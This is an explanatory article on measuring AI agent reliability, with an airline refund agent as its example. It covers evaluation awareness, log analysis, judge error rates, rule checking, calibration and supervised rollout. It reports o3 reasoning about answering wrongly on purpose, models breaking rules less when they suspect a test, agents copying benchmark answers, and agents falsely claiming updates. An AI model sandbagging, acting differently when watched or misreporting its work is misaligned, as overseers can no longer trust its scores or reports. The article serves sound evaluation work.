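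Even if two changes don't interact, their combined effect on the success rate depends on whether they make the agent fail the same tasks. Suppose an agent normally completes all 100 of its tasks, rewording alone makes it fail 10, and a tool fault alone makes it fail 20. With both changes, it will complete 80 if the 10 are among the 20, and 70 if the two groups don't overlap. It will complete fewer in either case if there are tasks it can complete under each change alone but not under both. For example, it may need a clear request to recognize that a tool has returned the wrong booking.

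Seven such conditions, each present or absent, make $2^7 = 128$ combinations to test, before any repeated runs. The airline could start with conditions it expects to occur together, such as tool failures and impatient customers during a storm. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only ordinary variation and accidental faults, so their ratios don't apply to a customer who hides instructions in a message to manipulate the agent.

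### When the model recognizes a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model detects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The model may detect this from an artificial scenario, an obviously invented name or a task that resembles a known benchmark. Evaluation awareness may affect how well the model performs, how carefully it behaves, or neither.

Kirgis and colleagues quote written reasoning in which o3 concluded that scoring too well on physics questions would be penalized, so it should answer incorrectly. They also cite a case where o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly. Reasoning in which a model considers underperforming therefore doesn't prove that its score is too low.

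In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied how models' behaviour changes when they recognise that they might be in an evaluation. The models' reasoning often included this recognition, and the researchers found evidence that the recognition itself made covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, less common.

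Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of its tests, and breaks a rule at a rate $r_1$ when it does and $r_0$ when it does not. Its measured rate is

$$a r_1 + (1-a) r_0$$

If an agent recognizes half of its tests as tests, and breaks a rule in 1 percent of those and 5 percent of the others, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 3 percent. In real use, if the agent never suspects a test and the situations are otherwise similar, the rate will be 5 percent.

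The bias can also go in the opposite direction. If GPT-6 Astra attacked more freely in AISI's tests because it took the targets to be fictional, $r_1$ was higher than $r_0$ and the tests overstated the risk. Evaluators therefore can't apply one standard correction to every score.

Measuring $a$ is also difficult. Counting the runs in which a model writes that it may be in a test misses those in which it recognizes the test but doesn't mention it. Comparing the counted runs with the rest can also mislead, because the most artificial scenarios may be both the easiest to recognize and the least tempting. A better experiment gives the model the same task with and without the signs of a test. For the airline, the experiment could replace invented customers and round prices with realistic ones, while keeping the request, the policy and the correct refund the same.

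## Judging the run as well as its result

Even a test that the agent cannot recognize as a test produces only a pass or a fail. Evaluators can learn more by reading the log, checking the agent's actions against rules, comparing its confidence with its results, and watching it work under supervision. None of these methods replaces the outcome score, and each misses some things.

### Reading logs in four steps

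Kirgis and colleagues define log analysis as the systematic study of what an agent receives, does and produces, and divide it into four steps.

The evaluator chooses a question first because it determines which mistakes matter. If the airline wants to know whether its agent ever deletes bookings, the main danger is a missed case, since a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm. If it wants to know whether agents that reread a booking before paying succeed more often, false alarms and missed cases both distort the answer.

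Next, the evaluator confirms that the record is complete. This can be difficult because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. To judge whether the agent took a forbidden shortcut, the evaluator must know all the instructions it received. Kirgis and colleagues also want the record to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

The third step is to write a rubric and test it. The evaluator begins with a broad question, reads examples, and narrows the question to a set of necessary and sufficient conditions. People then label runs that played no part in writing the rubric, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judging model's. In the airline audit that found faults in half the tasks, the comparison came out like this:

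| | Faulty tasks found, of 25 | Sound tasks flagged, of 25 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Amazon's reviewers | 20 | 4 | 83% |

The reference labels, which Kirgis and colleagues assigned by hand, are open to dispute, since Amazon's reviewers sometimes disagreed with them. The two models might also do worse on tasks that had no influence on the rubric.

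Finally, the evaluator compares the labels with the outcomes, first by counting how often each label appears in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the shortcuts occur in failed runs, they have not inflated the score. If a supposed cause of failure is more common in successful runs, the rubric may be wrong. The evaluator can then calculate a risk ratio. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs where it rereads the booking and in 60 of 100 where it doesn't. The ratio is 1.5, but rereading may not be the reason, because the agent might do it mostly on simple bookings. To find out, the airline could tell the agent to reread in a random half of its runs.

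Reading logs has exposed problems that don't show up in scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a cyber evaluation in which AISI found models refusing tasks or quietly dropping them, and both were scored as inability. In another, the research group Transluce raised performance by 10 percent just by installing missing Python packages.

### When most of the alarms are false

A judging model can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the airline wants to find conversations in which its agent misleads a customer about her rights, and this happens in 1 percent of runs. The judging model has a sensitivity of 95 percent, so it flags 95 percent of the misleading conversations. Its specificity is also 95 percent, so it correctly passes over 95 percent of the others. In 10,000 runs, we would expect:

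| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not misleading | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, or about 16 percent. In general, if the behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of runs, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi \times \text{sensitivity}}{\pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

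For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 99 percent.

The share of correct flags in one set of runs therefore doesn't carry over to another. GPT-5's 66 percent came from a set of tasks in which half were faulty. If only one task in 100 were faulty and GPT-5 made errors at the same rates, about 2 percent of its flags would be right.

The flags are still useful, because a person can read 590 conversations much more easily than 10,000. Reading the 590 would take about 49 hours at five minutes each. A second judging model with the same accuracy could filter the flags first. If its errors were independent of the first model's, about 115 flags would remain, 90 of them correct. If both models tended to make mistakes on the same kinds of conversation, the second would remove far fewer of the false flags.

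The judging model flags 5.9 percent of runs, but the airline should not report that figure as the share of customers its agent misleads. Correcting for the judging model's error rates gives the true share, 1 percent, but a small mistake in those rates can change the estimate a lot. If the airline believes the specificity is 94.5 percent when it is really 95, its estimate falls to less than half a percent.

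Missed cases are harder to measure. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that people check a balanced sample of the judging model's labels. If staff read 100 flagged and 100 unflagged conversations, they will get a fair idea of how many flags are right. But the five missed cases are spread over 9,410 conversations, so staff have only about a 5 percent chance of finding any of them. Planting known examples in the data would give a better estimate of sensitivity if the planted examples resemble real ones.

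Long logs are also hard for a model to judge in one piece. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, used 148 logs in which people had marked 841 errors. When GPT-5.4 read each log whole, only 29 percent of the places it flagged in GAIA runs matched a marked error, and only 7 percent in the longer SWE-bench runs. Some logs didn't fit into its context. When the same model judged one step at a time, with separate checks on the run as a whole, the figures rose to 82 percent for GAIA and 86 percent for SWE-bench.

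Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, the company behind the step-by-step method, and this measure does not count errors that the model missed. Still, the difference is large, and the reason for it is plausible. But judging steps separately can also miss problems. In one run, an agent had to find figures in a YouTube video and invented them instead. The checks on single steps caught the invented figures and a badly formed tool call, but only the checks on the whole run caught the poor search and the repeated failed attempts.

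### Checking actions against rules

Many rules are explicit enough to check one by one. AgentPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, extracts rules from an agent's instructions. These rules cover the content of replies, the order of actions, forbidden sequences and the values each tool accepts. For the airline tasks, it extracted 68 rules about replies and 36 about order. Checking a run's log against the rules costs about two cents.

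Mistakes can enter at either stage. When people compared ten extracted rules with the original instructions, nine were fully accurate and one had lost a condition. Losing a condition can change a rule a lot, for example from "refund the flight in full if the airline cancelled it" to "refund the flight in full".

Following the rules is also only loosely related to getting the right result. In a random pair of one failed and one successful run, AgentPex scores the failed run's replies lower 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Sharma and colleagues present AgentPex as an addition to the outcome check because an error in the database may not show up in a log of the conversation. They also warn that one mistake can count twice if it breaks two overlapping rules, and that developers may stop reading the alerts if trivial ones are mixed with serious ones.

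AgentPex also predicts a plan for each task and marks departures from it, which can penalize valid alternatives. If the plan for Ms Okafor's request is to cancel the Sunday flight and then refund it, an agent that refunds first departs from the plan but gives her the same result. Rabanser and colleagues found that when agents repeated a task, they were much more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order of those actions. A check that requires one order would therefore flag a lot of harmless variation. The airline could instead require the identity check and the customer's agreement to come before any change to a booking, and leave the order of the other steps open.

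GroundEval, Flynt's program for checking which evidence an agent consulted, takes this approach. A person approves a contract listing the records the agent must check and those it may not use, and the agent can choose its own route. Suppose someone asks whether an employee could have known on 5 March that a client was likely to leave. An agent might answer yes because of a report dated 12 March. Even if the answer is correct, the report didn't exist on 5 March, and a program can detect this from the dates.

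GroundEval can check only the tool calls that the software records. If the scaffold puts a document into the prompt in advance, no call appears in the log. The program also drafts its contract from an observed run, so a reviewer has to add any requirement that didn't come up in that run. Flynt tested one model on 96 questions about a synthetic company. On questions about cause and effect, the model's answers scored 0.06 with access to the company's documents and 0.22 without them, so the score may partly reflect something other than the use of evidence.

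### Work that the agent only claims to have done

Checks on tool calls are especially good at exposing false reports. In *Human-on-the-Bridge*, whose tests covered 23,500 agent turns in finance, healthcare and programming, agents claimed to have made updates that they never made. Once someone has identified such a claim, a program can look for the matching call, and the answer doesn't depend on how capable the judging model is.

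The two judging models that gave a plausible answer 0.85 or more had accepted a false report. The agent had concluded that a company page didn't exist, without opening the page that would have proved it wrong. One of the models praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the software that held the page). Flynt scored the answer 0 because it was false, so comparing it with a correct answer would also have exposed the error. The log also shows why the agent was wrong, since it had not searched where it needed to.

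Finding that an agent made a call proves less than finding that it didn't. An agent that uses the airline's cash-refund tool can truthfully report the call while Ms Okafor still has no money. The airline would also have to check that the call was the correct one and that the payment went through.

### How sure the agent is

An agent that can detect when it has probably failed can ask for help. Evaluators can test this ability by asking the agent after each run how likely it is to have succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish two properties of the answers. Calibration means that stated confidence matches the success rate. For example, a calibrated agent succeeds in about 80 percent of the runs where it states 80 percent confidence. Discrimination means that the agent states higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails.

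To measure calibration, they sort the $N$ runs into groups by stated confidence. If group $b$ has $n_b$ runs, an average confidence of $\bar{c}_b$ and a success rate of $\bar{y}_b$, the score is

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

For discrimination, they take every pair of one successful and one failed run and calculate the share in which the successful run has the higher confidence. They also use the Brier score, which combines both properties. With $c_i$ for the confidence in run $i$ and $y_i$ for its verdict, their version is

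$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose two agents both succeed 80 percent of the time. The first always states 80 percent confidence that it succeeded. The second states 99 percent when it has succeeded and 90 percent when it has failed.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 80% | 97% |
| Calibration | Perfect | Overconfident |
| Discrimination | None | Perfect |
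| Brier version | 0.840 | 0.838 |

The airline would much prefer the second agent, because it could send every run with confidence below 95 percent to staff and catch all the failures. The first agent's confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which customers need help. The Brier version gives the two agents nearly the same score, and it is the only measure of predictability in Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score.

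Among the 14 models tested, the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but mostly got worse on GAIA. A company should therefore not assume that a better calibrated model is also better at recognizing its own failures.

Faulty graders distort these measures as well. An agent that does a task correctly and is confident that it did will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, calibration was among the scores that improved most.

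### What written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning can reveal an intention that never affects the result. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly produces the same outcome as one that never considered it. They also cite agents that were supposed to research questions on the web. These agents noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", then copied its answers, which makes it much less likely that the copying was innocent.

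Reasoning without any such sign is weaker evidence, because models don't write down everything that influences them. Suppose an agent cheats in 10 percent of runs and its reasoning reveals this in 60 percent of those. If a run's reasoning looks clean, the chance that the agent cheated is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9} \approx 4\%$$

If the reasoning reveals only 20 percent of the cheating, the chance is 8 percent, hardly lower than before anyone read it.

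OpenAI reported in September 2026 that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. AISI had already found that models' reasoning often failed to reveal cheating. Evaluators can still use reasoning to decide which runs to investigate, but they should not clear an agent because its reasoning looks innocent. Flynt scores only what the agent did, which avoids this problem but misses intentions that the agent did not act on.

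### Evidence from supervised use

No test can fully imitate real customers and payments, so the airline could introduce its agent in stages so that early mistakes affect few people. At first the agent might only prepare refunds for staff to approve, then pay small refunds without approval, and later serve a tenth of all customers.

The evidence from each stage is also limited. A trial with staff approval doesn't show that the agent can work alone, and a trial with 1,000 customers will probably miss an error that affects one in 5,000. *Human-on-the-Bridge* therefore recommends combining logs from real use with tests designed to provoke failures.

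In an open-ended trial, the agent does a job with no fixed answer, such as clearing a week's backlog of complaints, and experienced staff examine everything it does. They may notice problems that nobody would have written a test for. But one week is a small sample, and the result depends on the reviewers' judgement.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a more formal way to qualify an agent for a specific workflow. They ask how much human review the work needs to reach a required success rate. In their example, a clinical audit, an agent reads a patient's records and answers questions such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states its confidence in each answer, and a clinician reviews the answers whose confidence is below a threshold.

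If the agent's answer stands in a share $c$ of cases, and is right in a fraction $a$ of those, while human review gets a fraction $a_h$ of the others right, the overall success rate is

$$R = ca + (1-c)a_h$$

Suppose the airline's agent is right 82 percent of the time, staff are right 95 percent of the time, and the airline wants 95 percent overall. If the agent is right 95 percent of the time on the 70 percent of cases it is most confident about, staff need to review only the other 30 percent. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, it is right only 82 percent of the time on the cases it handles alone, so staff have to review everything.

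Chatrath and colleagues found a smaller difference of this kind among real models. They ran 16 systems on 750 cases, chose each system's threshold on half of the cases, and tested it unchanged on the other half. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To meet a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2 percent of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6 percent.

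A system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the target. With 375 test cases and every outcome observed, it would need to succeed in nearly 80 percent of them to support a claim of 76 percent.

The main weakness is that no clinicians reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would be right 90 percent of the time, regardless of the case. Cases where an agent has low confidence may also be hard for clinicians, and then both systems would need more review or might not qualify. But the paper proposes reporting the lowest review accuracy at which a system still qualifies, which a hospital could compare with its own clinicians' record.

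Qualification also expires when the airline changes the model, the tools or the kinds of customers it serves, and the airline then has to run the agent again. If it changes only the definition of success, it can re-grade the old logs instead, provided they contain everything the new definition requires. If it changes only the target, it can recalculate from the existing results.

### Would better benchmarks be enough?

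Most of the problems found by reading logs are faults in a test, and fixing the test is often the better solution. The airline can catch many skipped identity checks by adding impostors to its tests. But someone has to discover the problem first, and Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators can't foresee every route a capable agent will find. They discovered the faults in the airline tasks by reading logs. Evaluators therefore need both log analysis and better benchmarks, and a benchmark that has passed one log review will need another when more capable agents attempt it.

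Another objection is that judging models make mistakes, so someone has to evaluate them too, perhaps with another model that also needs evaluating. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. The results of Madvil and colleagues support this when the judging model reads one step at a time, but not when it reads a long log all at once. Human labels end this chain of evaluation, but only for behaviours common enough that people can find examples to label.

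Reading logs also costs money that could pay for more runs. Kirgis and colleagues think reading a few logs closely is usually worth more than additional runs. That seems right when nobody has read any logs, because more runs can't reveal that the grader is wrong. If the evaluator already trusts the grader and wants to compare two similar agents, more runs are a better use of the money.

### What a report of success should state

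A success rate is much more useful when it comes with the facts needed to interpret it. For the airline's agent, a short report might look like this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, scaffold, prompt and tools; the provider and the spending limit |
| Cases | 400 requests drawn at random from last year's; none involved a moved flight |
| Results | 82% of 2,000 runs (five per request), with a 95% interval of 79 to 85%; all five runs succeeded on 61% of requests |
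| Grader | Database comparison; staff rechecked 100 passes and 100 failures and found 6 and 11 wrong |
| Shortcuts | A log search found 9 passes that used the cash-refund tool; the airline counted them as failures |
| Broken rules | 14 successful runs skipped the identity check |
| Human help | None during the runs |
| Limits | No real payments; the results apply only to this version of the system |

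With these figures, a reader can correct the score. If 6 percent of passes and 11 percent of failures are wrong, the agent really succeeded in about

$$0.82 \times 0.94 + 0.18 \times 0.11 \approx 79\%$$

of runs. The reader can also see that the test provides no evidence about moved flights, and that the airline should fix the identity check before real customers use the agent. If staff had approved or corrected some of the refunds, the report would need to give the share they reviewed and how often they were right, as Chatrath and colleagues recommend.

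Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release the logs as well, so others can check the claims. But logs of real refunds contain names and payment details, and published test logs can leak answers into later models' training data. They suggest removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.
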